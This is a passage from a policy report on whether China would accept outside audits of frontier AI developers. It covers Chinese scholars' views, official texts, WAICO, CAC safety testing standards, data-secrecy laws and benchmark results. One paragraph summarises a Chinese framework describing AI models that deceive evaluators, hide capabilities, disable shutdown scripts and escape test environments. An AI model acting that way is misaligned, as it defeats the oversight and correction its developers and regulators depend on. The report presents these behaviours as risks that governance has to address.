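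The claim that these writers want checks to be reciprocal is mostly an inference, though a strong one. Neither Dong nor the Venice signatories write that China should open its developers to checks only if the United States does the same. But Dong's objection to American standards for American products makes little sense unless she expects the same tests to apply to both countries. Shih and colleagues likewise describe verification as a way for each country to know that others are upholding shared commitments.

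There is less evidence that China would insist on not staying second permanently. Salib attributes that demand to Beijing. Among the CISS scholars, the closest statements are Dong's charge that the language of safety can be used to shut out a competitor and Xiao's request about sanctions. Both scholars object to new barriers, which is a smaller demand than parity. The Venice signatories avoid the question by asking states to treat safety as an area of cooperation separate from their competition over capabilities. States could keep the two separate under a rule that every developer must test its models before release, but they could hardly do so under a cap on training, which would keep the trailing country behind.

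### Chinese opinion beyond the dialogues

Corvino and Li (2024) note in *Survey* that public survey data on how people in China see the risks of AI are rare. On 18–20 April 2024, they polled 1,028 students, about half from Tsinghua and half from Peking University, through online forums open only to current students. They paid each participant between 3 and 20 yuan.

| Question | Agreed | Disagreed |
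|---|---|---|
| AI will be developed safely without US-China cooperation | 26% | 61% |
| The Chinese government should regulate AI | 85% | 6% |
| The world should pause large-scale AI development for at least six months | 35% | 43% |
| AI will do more good than harm | 80% | 7% |
| AI could eventually threaten the human race | 17% | 64% |

These students wanted rules and cooperation, but more of them opposed a pause than supported one. In the American polls that Corvino and Li cite for comparison, between 51% and 61% supported a pause. A survey by the Center for Long-Term AI in Beijing also found more support for rules than for a pause. About 91% of its Chinese respondents wanted a mandatory ethics, safety and governance framework for every large model used in social services, while 27% supported a six-month halt to training systems more powerful than GPT-4. This is consistent with the view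 that China would accept safety rules more readily than limits on development.

The student poll cannot support much more than that. Corvino and Li warn that students at two elite universities do not represent the country, and that people in an authoritarian system may give the answers they think are expected. The poll was anonymous, but participants had to submit their WeChat IDs to receive payment. The questions on regulation and on cooperation with America were the two with political implications, and the majority on each agreed with the government's position. Corvino and Li also did not ask about audits or inspectors, so a student who favours cooperation may be thinking of joint research. The poll also came more than two years before Moonshot released Kimi K3, a Chinese model so close to the American frontier that, by Xiao's account, it shocked Silicon Valley.

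Evidence from Chinese companies is scarcer still. Tang Jie, the founder of the AI developer Z.ai, signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, an appeal for limits on what AI may do, but his signature does not show that his company would accept an audit.

### Whether these scholars speak for anyone in power

One objection is that the people who attend such dialogues do not make policy. Xiao herself writes that both countries have an "expertise-authority gap", because companies and universities have much of the knowledge about frontier risks while governments have the power to act.

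Some of the Chinese participants are nonetheless fairly close to official institutions. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) memo updated in October 2026, names Yao, Xue and the scientist Zeng Yi among the leaders of CnAISDA, China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. CnAISDA may have begun with scholars more than with ministries. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* describes researchers from Tsinghua and two other institutions launching what looks like the same body in early 2025.

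The others are further from government. Dong, Xiao and Sun work at a university centre. Wang Dong, who co-wrote the joint paper, is a professor of international relations at Peking University, and his co-author Zhang Xueyu is a research assistant there. A year earlier, in *全球人工智能治理的中国愿景*, Wang and Zhang (2025) had praised China's official programme for AI governance as a workable path to cooperation. Their co-author Lu Chuanying is at Tongji University in Shanghai. In *Trump Administration 2.0 and the New Stage of China-US AI Competition*, Lu and Cai (2025) see considerable room for the two countries to cooperate on AI safety, technical standards and stopping the spread of intelligent weapons. These scholars' views fit their government's stated aims, but nothing about their jobs suggests that they can make commitments on its behalf.

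They also form a small circle. The Safe AI Forum hosted the Venice dialogue and published the joint paper. Lu contributed an essay to the CISS report. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, another author of the joint paper, co-chairs a research network with Zeng, according to the Liu Chao Lab at Beijing Normal University. Agreement among these documents is therefore weaker evidence than if their authors had reached the same view separately.

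Defenders of the dialogues reply that the talks are meant to prepare for official negotiations. CISS and the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, have held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI and international security since October 2019 and have published three reports on terminology alone. Sun argues that such work builds an expert consensus that can eventually support official negotiations. The scientists sometimes reach officials directly. After the IDAIS meeting in Shanghai, they presented their statement to senior Chinese officials and technology executives, according to *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, the organisers' account. Nobody has reported how the officials responded.

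The Chinese texts are also worth taking seriously because a scholar at a prominent state university would be unlikely to publish an argument for outside checks on AI if the authorities had ruled the idea out. Dong's article suggests that Beijing tolerates the discussion, though this does not mean it agrees with her.

Some American officials also distrust the dialogues, alleging that China uses them for spying, ChinaTechNews reported. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former officials recommend the renewed government talks because they would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. A Chinese security official could read that as grounds for keeping his own experts at home. Xiao says that direct contact between researchers has already become harder, and that some fear consequences for their employers or their future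 travel. The Carnegie Endowment would reduce the risk by reserving the more sensitive exchanges for governments. Contacts still continue. *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that a delegation from Concordia AI, a safety group in Beijing, visited OpenAI's headquarters in October 2026 to discuss international cooperation.

Few people in China seem to be working on tools for verifying AI treaties. About 40 specialists met in Berkeley to plan such tools, and Cankaya, in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, reports their judgment that a community working on treaty verification was "essentially nonexistent" in mainland China. The joint paper shows that some Chinese scholars have taken up the subject, but Wang and Lu study international politics, and jointly designed checks would also need Chinese engineers. The Berkeley group disagreed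 about whether finished tools would change leaders' minds. Some thought reliable verification would remove the main argument for racing. Others thought governments currently expect to gain more from speed than from restraint, and that better tools alone would not change this.

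## What the Chinese government says it wants

Chinese scholars can argue for outside checks on AI developers, but only their government can agree to them. The government has set out its position mainly in four texts. Xi Jinping announced the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023) at a forum in October 2023. China's UN ambassador sent it to the Secretary-General within days, in the *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (United Nations, 2023). The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025), a longer list of proposals, came out of the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. Xi addressed the same conference in person a year later and, in *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026), called for AI that stays under human control and for rules that do not favour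 one country's security over another's.

On 16 July 2026, the day before that speech, 29 states signed an agreement to found the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China had proposed. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, lists six functions for the new body in an article-by-article review of the agreement. Inspection is not one of them, and the other three texts do not mention inspection by outsiders either.

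| | Initiative (2023) | Action Plan (2025) | Xi's speech (2026) | WAICO agreement (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | A testing and assessment system based on levels of risk | Risk testing and evaluation; "mutual recognition platforms for safety assessment" | No tests named; technical monitoring and early warning | Not a listed function |
| Traceability | AI that can be "reviewed, monitored, and traced" | States to "explore" ways of tracing AI services | Absent | Not a listed function |
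| Shared standards | Norms and standards resting on broad consensus | Work through the existing international standards bodies | Coordinated rules and technical standards | Members align rules and technical standards |
| Sovereignty | Suppliers of AI respect other countries' sovereignty and laws | Respect for sovereignty and for differences in development | No direct mention | Respect for national sovereignty |
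| Equal rights | Equal rights for all countries to develop and use AI | Equitable and inclusive development | No "new historical injustice" in AI | A fair and non-discriminatory environment for development |
| Inspection by outsiders | Absent | Absent | Absent | Not a listed function |

### Testing and tracing, but by whom?

In its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, the foreign ministry asked developers to make AI that can be "reviewed, monitored, and traced", but did not specify who would review it. It also asked suppliers of AI to obey the laws of the countries they sell to. A foreign regulator could therefore presumably review a Chinese product sold in its own market without contradicting the Initiative. The Initiative does not address whether that regulator could examine the developer in China.

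The tracing proposed in 2025 is meant to prevent misuse of AI services. China Daily, a state newspaper, explained that it would allow supervision over the whole life of a system, most likely by the Chinese state. Dong's tamper-evident records would be one way to trace a service and might still be useful to foreigners, but Beijing has not offered to share such records. The Action Plan favours open exchange of technical documents but limits the free flow of technology to "non-sensitive" resources, and a security official could easily classify an unreleased model or a data centre's layout as sensitive.

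The phrase about mutual recognition is more promising, because it comes closest of all the ideas in the four texts to one state depending on another's checks. Under mutual recognition, a regulator in one country accepts the results of tests done in another, so a developer need not repeat them. No foreign inspector has to visit the developer, but a regulator who relies on a foreign laboratory would normally want to know how it tests, whether it is competent, and whether it is protected from outside pressure. However, the ministry lists mutual recognition among ways for leading countries to help developing ones, next to joint laboratories and training courses, rather than under safety. This suggests that the ministry was thinking more about trade and assistance than about verifying a treaty.

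Beijing also wants the tests to be based on standards it has helped write. The Action Plan names the International Telecommunication Union and two other standards bodies as places to agree on them. Dong's complaint about American standards for American products suggests that she and her government want the same thing on this point, at least.

### An organisation without inspectors

SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) counts 37 WAICO member states, including eight that joined after the founding ceremony. Members include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, South Africa and Iran. Neither the United States nor any other major Western democracy has joined. The organisation is meant to train people, match suppliers of AI with countries that need it, coordinate rules and standards, and support the work of the UN. It covers only civilian AI.

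A Council of all the members decides by consensus if possible, and otherwise by a two-thirds majority of those present and voting, so on paper the other members could outvote China. The Council can create subsidiary bodies, so they could also set up a working group on testing. But a member can leave on a year's notice, and Magliveras's account mentions no rule that would oblige a state to admit anyone to a laboratory.

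China could have proposed a stronger WAICO. Eight days after the signing, Jianyun Huang, a law researcher at Sun Yat-sen University, published a design for a much stronger one in Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026). Huang's model for securing compliance is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which conducts on-site inspections. States would first sign a general convention, then add protocols as they agreed on more. One protocol could create a facility for evaluating frontier models. Huang also borrows a milder measure from civil aviation, where states must notify the International Civil Aviation Organization if they depart from an international standard.

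The gap between this design and the actual agreement is some evidence that Beijing did not want inspections, since a founding treaty is a much more obvious place to provide for them than a speech. The evidence is weaker than it looks because few of WAICO's members build frontier models. An inspectorate would have had little to examine outside China, and the Americans would have been exempt. A government willing to accept mutual checks could still have rejected that arrangement.

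### Beijing's reasons

Xi asked other countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI. The Initiative had already objected to "exclusive groups" and to "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply of AI technology. Both reflect a worry that the leading country will decide what counts as safe, withhold chips or models from anyone who falls short, and so use safety rules to keep its lead. Thorbecke thinks Chinese officials learned to worry about this by watching Washington justify blacklists and export controls on national security grounds.

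Beijing may soon impose similar restrictions. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) cites press reports from July that Chinese authorities were considering tighter export controls on advanced AI models, including some not yet released. The heads of Chinese laboratories told Graylin that they had felt no pressure to stop publishing their weights, so the policy may be narrow or still in dispute. If it goes ahead, it will weaken China's complaint about other countries' restrictions. It would also mean that Beijing now sees its best models as secrets, which would make it harder to show them to a foreign auditor before release.

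Chinese officials also want rules made at the United Nations, which the Action Plan calls "the main channel". They argue that a technology affecting everyone should not be governed by the few countries that build it. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, made the same point at the Shanghai conference, saying that every nation "needs a seat at the table", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). China can expect more sympathy at the UN than in a group of rich democracies. But the UN cannot currently send inspectors to check anyone's AI systems, and Magliveras doubts that its present AI bodies can produce binding law and finds no discussion there of a treaty to regulate AI.

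China has not worked strictly through the UN. In 2023 it supported talks "within the United Nations framework" on an institution to govern AI, but the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is independent. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as following the purposes of the UN Charter, which is a looser tie. Michael Caster of the human rights group ARTICLE 19, quoted in CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance*, says Beijing increasingly uses the phrase "true multilateralism" to justify parallel institutions under its own leadership. Graylin thinks such critics are right about China's intent, but finds that WAICO's actual programme overlaps closely with what the UN wants to do for poorer countries.

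China's other constant theme is development. Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places on training courses and seminars over five years, and an AI weather-warning system for 30 states. Other governments share this interest. The UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July 2026, received more than 1,500 submissions. Most non-government groups ranked safety first, while governments gave priority to building their own capacity. Governments with little AI industry have little reason to spend diplomatic effort on inspecting frontier laboratories, and they may see a cap on computing as benefiting countries that already have plenty. China counts itself a developing country, so it can present its own objection to such a cap as one these governments share.

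### The quarrel of September 2026

On 12 September, twelve days before Trump and Xi were due to meet, Dario Amodei published an essay arguing that the AI industry had to slow down. He wanted the United States and China to agree on a "speed limit" for development, or at least to promise not to use AI to make biological weapons. He also asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and the equipment for making them, and to act against smuggling and Chinese companies' remote use of data centres abroad.

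China's commerce ministry responded to the essay by Monday, calling it "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI", according to the state-run *Global Times*, cited in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). The newspaper also included the views of three researchers. Xiang Ligang, who comments on technology policy, said Amodei contradicts himself by accepting that pacing would eventually need China's cooperation while wanting to slow China down and widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Liu Shaoshan, who works on robotics in Shenzhen, said that once people describe AI as deciding national security and the future of civilisation, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure" rather than an ordinary business.

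The same Monday, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the American debate "fear-mongering" that "will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance", according to *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026). Trump wrote that day that the only guardrail his country needed was a strong and smart president, and he told an audience by telephone that nothing Amodei had said would stop American progress. He thus rejected, almost at once, the main proposal of an essay that the commerce ministry had taken as proof of American policy.

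Beijing did not respond in the same way to all three proposals made that month. It clearly refused the American terms, because the commerce ministry's accusation of hegemony makes sense only as a reply to the demands about chips. It very probably refused the slowdown too, and might have done so even without the chip demands. Xi had told the Shanghai conference to seize a "rare, historic opportunity", and George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, says Xi sees AI as a once-in-a-lifetime chance to change the technological balance of power. A government with that view would want a strong reason to slow down, even if the terms were equal.

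Amodei also proposed in September that every frontier company admit outside evaluators, and the official remarks that Stan and *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* quote contain no objection to evaluators or audits. Xiao criticised Amodei's motives in a state newspaper, yet her own essay calls for joint work with the Americans on testing, so Beijing evidently permits both positions. Paul Triolo, who advises companies on China's technology policy, says Xi wants a "serious dialogue on frontier AI model safety", although the two governments have yet to agree on how to test models or which ones to test. It is also unclear whether China would let anyone else carry out the tests.

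### What Chinese officials fear

For some years, Chinese officials have talked about AI escaping control. Zhang Jun, then China's UN ambassador, told the Security Council in July 2023 that people must keep "the ability to press the stop button at critical moments", and called for evaluation throughout an AI system's life. In January 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang told the World Economic Forum that reckless competition between countries would bring a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that everybody ignores.

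Xi's own words carry more weight. In Shanghai he called for constant improvement of measures "to forestall loss of control". Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, calls this his first known reference to loss of control in AI specifically. She warns against reading too much into it. In Chinese policy, "controllable" technology can mean technology that is politically obedient, secure against hackers or made in China, and she is not sure the leadership shares Western safety researchers' concerns.

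MIRI collected many of these statements in a memo to show that China wants to coordinate. The memo quotes Xi's sentence on laws, monitoring and human control, but omits the next one, in which he objects to stretching the idea of national security. Both sentences belong to the same point in his speech, and a negotiator who had read only the first would be unprepared for the objection.

The memo also quotes Xue Lan of CnAISDA, who is close to the government. On a panel with the American senator Bernie Sanders in April 2026, Xue said that existing agreements on AI "are fragmented and not as effective as they should be". He was criticizing the current arrangements and arguing for better ones, not announcing a policy.

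Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, is much closer to power. In his September 2026 essay, often read as a sign that Beijing is growing more worried, he called for more government oversight of AI, but the danger he described was to the Communist Party's control of the country. A leader who fears political rumours can deal with them by supervising Chinese companies more closely, and would gain nothing from involving foreigners in inspections. He would have a reason to want rivals inspected if he feared that an AI system would escape its makers' control, because an accident in California could affect Shanghai.

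Reports from lower levels of government are mixed. Contacts close to the regulators told Graylin in July that "safety" in practice meant security and control of information, and that few developers gave priority to loss of control. He expects Beijing to be more receptive to proposals about shared defences against criminals and terrorists than to proposals about loss of control. Thorbecke, citing Concordia AI, reports that official concern has moved from what AI systems can say to what they can do, as companies release systems that act on their own. Both accounts could be accurate if official priorities are still changing.

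### How far the words can be trusted

Official texts of this kind are written to leave room for either accepting or refusing foreign audits. Beijing could use its published language to support them, by citing "reviewed, monitored, and traced", or to oppose them, by citing national sovereignty. But sovereignty doesn't rule out audits, since states that admit nuclear inspectors under a treaty used their sovereignty to sign it.

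The texts are a better guide to what China would object to. Since 2023 it has asked for "equal rules for all countries", and it has repeatedly condemned restricting trade in the name of security. China would therefore find it awkward to accept a scheme that exempted American laboratories or came with new limits on chips. A scheme that applied the same test to both countries, under a standard both had helped to write, would contradict none of the four texts. Beijing could accept such a scheme without publicly reversing its position, though that does not make its consent likely.

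China's position may also change. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, recalls that Chinese officials treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant concern while those models lagged behind the frontier. As the models approached it, she argues, the leadership had more to gain from appearing responsible to foreign governments and customers. She leaves open whether the change is sincere. If she is right about the cause, what China said or refused in 2023 is already a poor guide to what it would accept in 2027.

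Private conversations add a little evidence. Several people in Shanghai, whom Graylin does not name, told him without being asked that they would support an international standard for safety evaluation modelled on the nuclear agency, perhaps linked to the UN. They also doubted that the United States would honour an agreement. Sceptics reply that Beijing gives up nothing by making such offers. Graylin accepts their point about motive but would judge each offer by whether it lets outsiders check something they cannot check now. WAICO's first programme of work will be an early chance to apply that test, since its Council could take up common evaluation methods or confine itself to training courses.

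## What Chinese developers disclose now, at home and abroad

Chinese developers disclose more than their reputation suggests, but mostly to their own government. They tell foreign regulators much less, and Chinese law limits what they may tell them. Several developers also publish their models, which foreigners can then test. A Chinese offer would let outsiders check something new only if it went beyond what these disclosures and published models already allow.

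### What a developer files before release

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, requires an algorithm filing and a security assessment from any developer whose service could shape public opinion or mobilise people. In practice this covers most chatbots open to the public.

The algorithm filing comes from rules that took effect in March 2022. A company tells the CAC its algorithm's type and purpose and submits a risk assessment. The CAC puts a short description in a public register but does not publish the assessment.

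The security assessment comes from the Interim Measures on generative AI, which seven agencies issued in July 2023. A developer applies to a provincial office of the CAC with its assessment report, user agreement, rules for labelling training data, list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. The developer also gives officials access to the model so they can prompt it themselves. The CAC had registered 302 generative AI services by the end of 2024.

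The process can include something close to an on-site audit. An employee of a Hangzhou AI company told the Financial Times in 2024 that a special team had come to the office and worked from a conference room. The company failed the first time, for reasons it did not fully understand, and passed only after months. Under the Interim Measures, officials inspecting a company can also ask where its training data came from and how its algorithms work.

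Chinese developers are therefore used to Chinese inspectors. But the Interim Measures apply only to technology that a company offers to the public in mainland China. A developer need not file anything about a model that it uses only internally, so even the Chinese government may learn little about such models from these filings. Apollo Research expects some of the worst risks to arise from internal use.

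### What the tests look for

Developers prepare the assessment using a national standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. DeepSeek, MiniMax, Alibaba's cloud company and Baidu helped draft it, along with universities and a research institute of the police ministry. The standard is formally a recommendation, but a developer has good reason to meet it because the CAC's filing system relies on it.

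A developer has to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it monthly. The developer also needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, at least 500 that it should not refuse, and a library of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly. An assessor then takes samples.

| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items for each type, such as text or images | 96% acceptable |
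| Training data, scanned by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| The model's answers, read by people | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| The model's answers, scanned by software | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | Refuses at most 5% |

An answer is acceptable if it contains none of 31 listed risks. Eight are classed as violations of "socialist core values", including subverting the state, harming the national image, encouraging separatism, and promoting terrorism, violence or pornography. Nine concern discrimination, five concern commercial wrongs such as copyright infringement, and seven concern harm to other people's health, reputation or privacy. The last two are inaccurate answers and useless answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

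None of the 31 risks explicitly covers biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. An assessor could treat a recipe for a nerve agent as a threat to national security or to someone's health, but developers don't have to write questions about it. The main question bank must have at least 50 questions on each of the 17 risks concerning politics and discrimination, but only 20 on each of the others.

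The questions meant to catch excessive refusals must cover political subjects too, including China's system of government, beliefs, history and "heroic martyrs", so a developer cannot pass simply by making its model refuse to discuss China.

The pass marks would work poorly in a test for dangerous capabilities. Suppose a bank has exactly 2,000 questions, including 50 on each of four risks. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about 25 questions on each of the four. Since the model may fail 100 questions, it could fail every question on all four risks and still pass. The refusal test is stricter, but a model could still pass it after answering every question it should refuse on one of the 17 risks.

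The sample sizes are more useful. If a model refused all of 300 randomly chosen questions about making weapons, an assessor could say with 95% confidence that it would answer fewer than about 1% of such questions. China could adapt its present system to a rule like this by changing the questions and the pass mark. China would still need other tests to show what a model can do once someone has removed its safeguards.

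Under the standard, an assessor also reads training records, security audits and logs, and interviews staff, including those who monitor the service. This resembles the access to "staff, systems and records" that the Venice signatories wanted, though the assessor uses it to look for different problems. The American think tank that translated the standard doubts that China can enforce the stricter parts, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

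The public learns far less than the assessor. A company has to publish the purpose of its service and the people it suits. It also has to tell users about the service's limitations and summarize the models and algorithms behind it. The standard does not require the company to publish test results.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, has been paying more attention to severe risks. It issued a general framework for AI safety in 2024 and has revised it every September since. The 2025 edition added principles for grading risks, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) interpreted that edition as a sign of growing concern about the misuse of open models and loss of control of AI.

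TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes models that deceive evaluators, hide what they can do, refuse users' instructions and acquire computer access without permission. It cites industry reports of models that disabled shutdown scripts and of others that escaped test environments and broke into real systems. It also calls for research into shared rules on catastrophic risks. In the English text that MIRI quotes, TC260 writes that the possibility of AI development exceeding human control "demands attention and vigilance".

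The framework came out on 14 September 2026, at the opening of a national cybersecurity week in Jinan (China Daily, *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary*, 2026). The same day, the foreign ministry dismissed the American debate about slowing AI as fear-mongering, but Beijing's technical advisers evidently take some of the dangers raised in that debate seriously.

TC260 also complains that outsiders find it hard to audit the safety mechanisms of closed models, because the developer designs them alone and does not explain the rules. It criticises open models because anyone can remove their safeguards and the developer cannot repair every copy. The first complaint applies more to American companies than to most Chinese ones. Beijing could use it to argue for audits of OpenAI and Anthropic, but would then find it harder to refuse audits of China's own unreleased models.

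The framework is guidance, not law. In 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen Yuheng of the China University of Political Science and Law called it a ruler that regulators can measure companies against. In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's data and technology centre said that China urgently needs regular professional tests for poisoned training data, back doors in open-source components and the strength of safeguards. In the same article, Li Yangchun of a state cyberspace institute described a system that combines companies' own assessments, third-party checks and spot checks by regulators.

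China does not yet seem to have an independent body that could carry out those third-party checks on every frontier model. The Shanghai AI Laboratory probably has the best technical skills. But Paul Triolo, writing with Graylin and colleagues, finds little public evidence that it can legally demand access to unreleased models from companies such as Alibaba or DeepSeek, or that its findings automatically affect a regulator's decision. It also builds its own models, so it would be judging its competitors.

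### Laws against answering foreign authorities

Article 36 of China's Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, would apply if a foreign regulator asked a developer for a copy of its CAC file. It forbids anyone in China to give data stored there to a foreign judicial or law enforcement body without approval from the Chinese authorities. A company that breaks this rule can be fined up to 1 million yuan or, if the consequences are serious, fined up to 5 million yuan and stripped of its business licence. The Personal Information Protection Law has a similar rule for personal data.

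The Chinese term for law enforcement usually includes administrative agencies that enforce regulations, so Article 36 would probably apply to a request from the European Commission, which can fine AI developers. A Chinese developer can obey the EU's AI Act in order to sell there, but may need Beijing's permission to prove to the Commission that it has.

Article 36 seems to leave some room for private evaluators, since a nonprofit such as METR is not a law enforcement body. The secrecy laws leave less room. The Counter-Espionage Law, revised in 2023, covers state secrets and other documents and data "related to national security and interests", a phrase it does not define. The 2024 revision of the State Secrets Law added protection for "work secrets", official information that is not a state secret but could do harm if it leaked. An engineer who explained a training run to a foreign visitor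 could not be sure that doing so was legal, especially if the model had government customers.

These laws bar companies from cooperating without state approval, but the state can still agree to cooperate. Article 36 requires Chinese authorities to handle foreign requests under treaties, or on the basis of equality and reciprocity. A treaty on AI could therefore provide the approval in advance, and Beijing has already let American inspectors examine the auditors of Chinese companies. The laws are better evidence that China wants close control over such access than that it would never grant it.

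### Chinese companies and foreign regulators

On 28 January 2025, days after DeepSeek's chatbot became famous, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked the two companies behind it what personal data they collected, how they used it to train models and whether they stored it in China. They replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The Garante found the answer wholly inadequate and, two days after its request, ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data.

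DeepSeek refused outright, but the objection the Garante reported was about jurisdiction, not Chinese secrecy. DeepSeek was more accommodating with other regulators. In South Korea, it admitted in February 2025 that it had paid too little attention to local privacy law, and it suspended downloads of its app until it had revised its privacy policy. Italy's competition authority opened a separate case that June over DeepSeek's weak warnings about false answers, and closed it after the company promised clearer warnings.

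DeepSeek thus gave way when a regulator wanted changes to a product and the market was worth keeping. None of these regulators asked to see how the company tests for dangerous capabilities, so we can infer little from these cases about how it would respond to that request.

Developers who sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI have a recognised way to show that they comply with the AI Act, and those with the most capable models promise to send reports on severe risks to the European Commission. The first list of signatories, which the Commission published in August 2025, included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, but no Chinese company. Meta had refused to sign, and xAI had accepted only the chapter on safety and security.

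A company that does not sign the code must still obey the Act. Developers of open-weight models are exempt from some of the documentation requirements, unless the Commission considers the model a systemic risk, which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself and impose fines. Its best-known dispute since then is with American developers, so it is still unclear how a Chinese developer would respond.

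Article 36 applies to data stored in China, so a Chinese developer could try to avoid a conflict between the two legal systems by keeping its safety documents with a representative in Europe. But the secrecy laws would apply to sending the documents there.

### What companies publish voluntarily

In May 2024, sixteen companies at a summit in Seoul promised to publish safety frameworks setting out which risks they would consider intolerable and what they would do if a model came close to posing one. The only Chinese company among them was Zhipu, now called Z.ai. That December, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed a domestic set of commitments. In *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, Singer (2025) finds that the wording of the two sets of commitments is sometimes identical. In both, companies promise to look for severe threats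 by attacking their own models and to be open about what the models can do and where they fall short.

The main difference from the Seoul commitments is that the Chinese companies did not promise to set red lines. They promised more than the Seoul signatories on protecting data and infrastructure, and on the safety of open-source projects. Singer suggests that red lines may have looked too restrictive when Beijing wanted to show support for the industry. He also thinks the Chinese commitments deserve some weight because a body under the industry ministry organised them, and its earlier pledges became the basis for binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

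Companies in other countries have done more to keep the promise to publish safety frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that had published one, including companies in South Korea and the United Arab Emirates but none in China. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025) compared eight developers and found public frameworks at all except Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Z.ai had therefore not yet kept the promise it made in Seoul eighteen months earlier.

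A published framework is not necessarily demanding. According to the Future of Life Institute, the American company xAI allowed its model to answer up to one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. China's refusal test allows the same failure rate, but xAI applied it to knowledge that could help someone make a weapon.

Wider comparisons also rank the Chinese companies low, along with some American ones. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, gave DeepSeek 32 points out of 100 in December 2025 and Alibaba 26. Anthropic got 46, OpenAI 35, Meta 31 and xAI 14. In the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index of the same month, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Meta and xAI a D, and Alibaba a D−. On both indexes, the gap between the best and worst American companies is wider than the gap between the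 worst American companies and the Chinese ones.

Some Chinese developers publish evaluations. DeepSeek included a safety assessment of its R1 model in a paper in *Nature* in September 2025, and rated the model's safety as moderate, about the same as that of an OpenAI model from the previous year. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework for frontier risks in July 2025, and the laboratory then tested Chinese and foreign models for dangers such as biological misuse and deception. But a state-backed laboratory can publish such findings more easily than a company with a product to sell.

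Moonshot, the company behind the Kimi models, went further when it released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. It said that it had removed cyberattack material from the training data, and that this had lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81% (The Next Web, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, 2026). The previous model had scored 33%, so filtering removed about a sixth of the improvement.

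This disclosure is useful, partly because the result does not make Moonshot look especially good. Outsiders can test whether the released model scores about 81%. The rest of the claim needs an auditor, because only someone with access to Moonshot's records could confirm that the company removed the data, or that a version scoring 90.5% existed and what became of it.

### What foreigners learn by testing the models themselves

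The American government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), regularly tests Chinese open-weight models. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks covering hacking, software engineering, science, mathematics and abstract reasoning. Its staff ran the published model on rented chips with the settings DeepSeek recommends. They first reproduced one of DeepSeek's published results to check their setup.

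| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | OpenAI GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 90% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 74% | 81% |
| ARC-AGI-2, non-public set (abstract puzzles) | 46% | 79% |
| PortBench, non-public (rewriting programs in another language) | 44% | 78% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 32% | 71% |

CAISI (2026) combined the results with a method from educational testing, which treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the chance of success is

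p = 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ))

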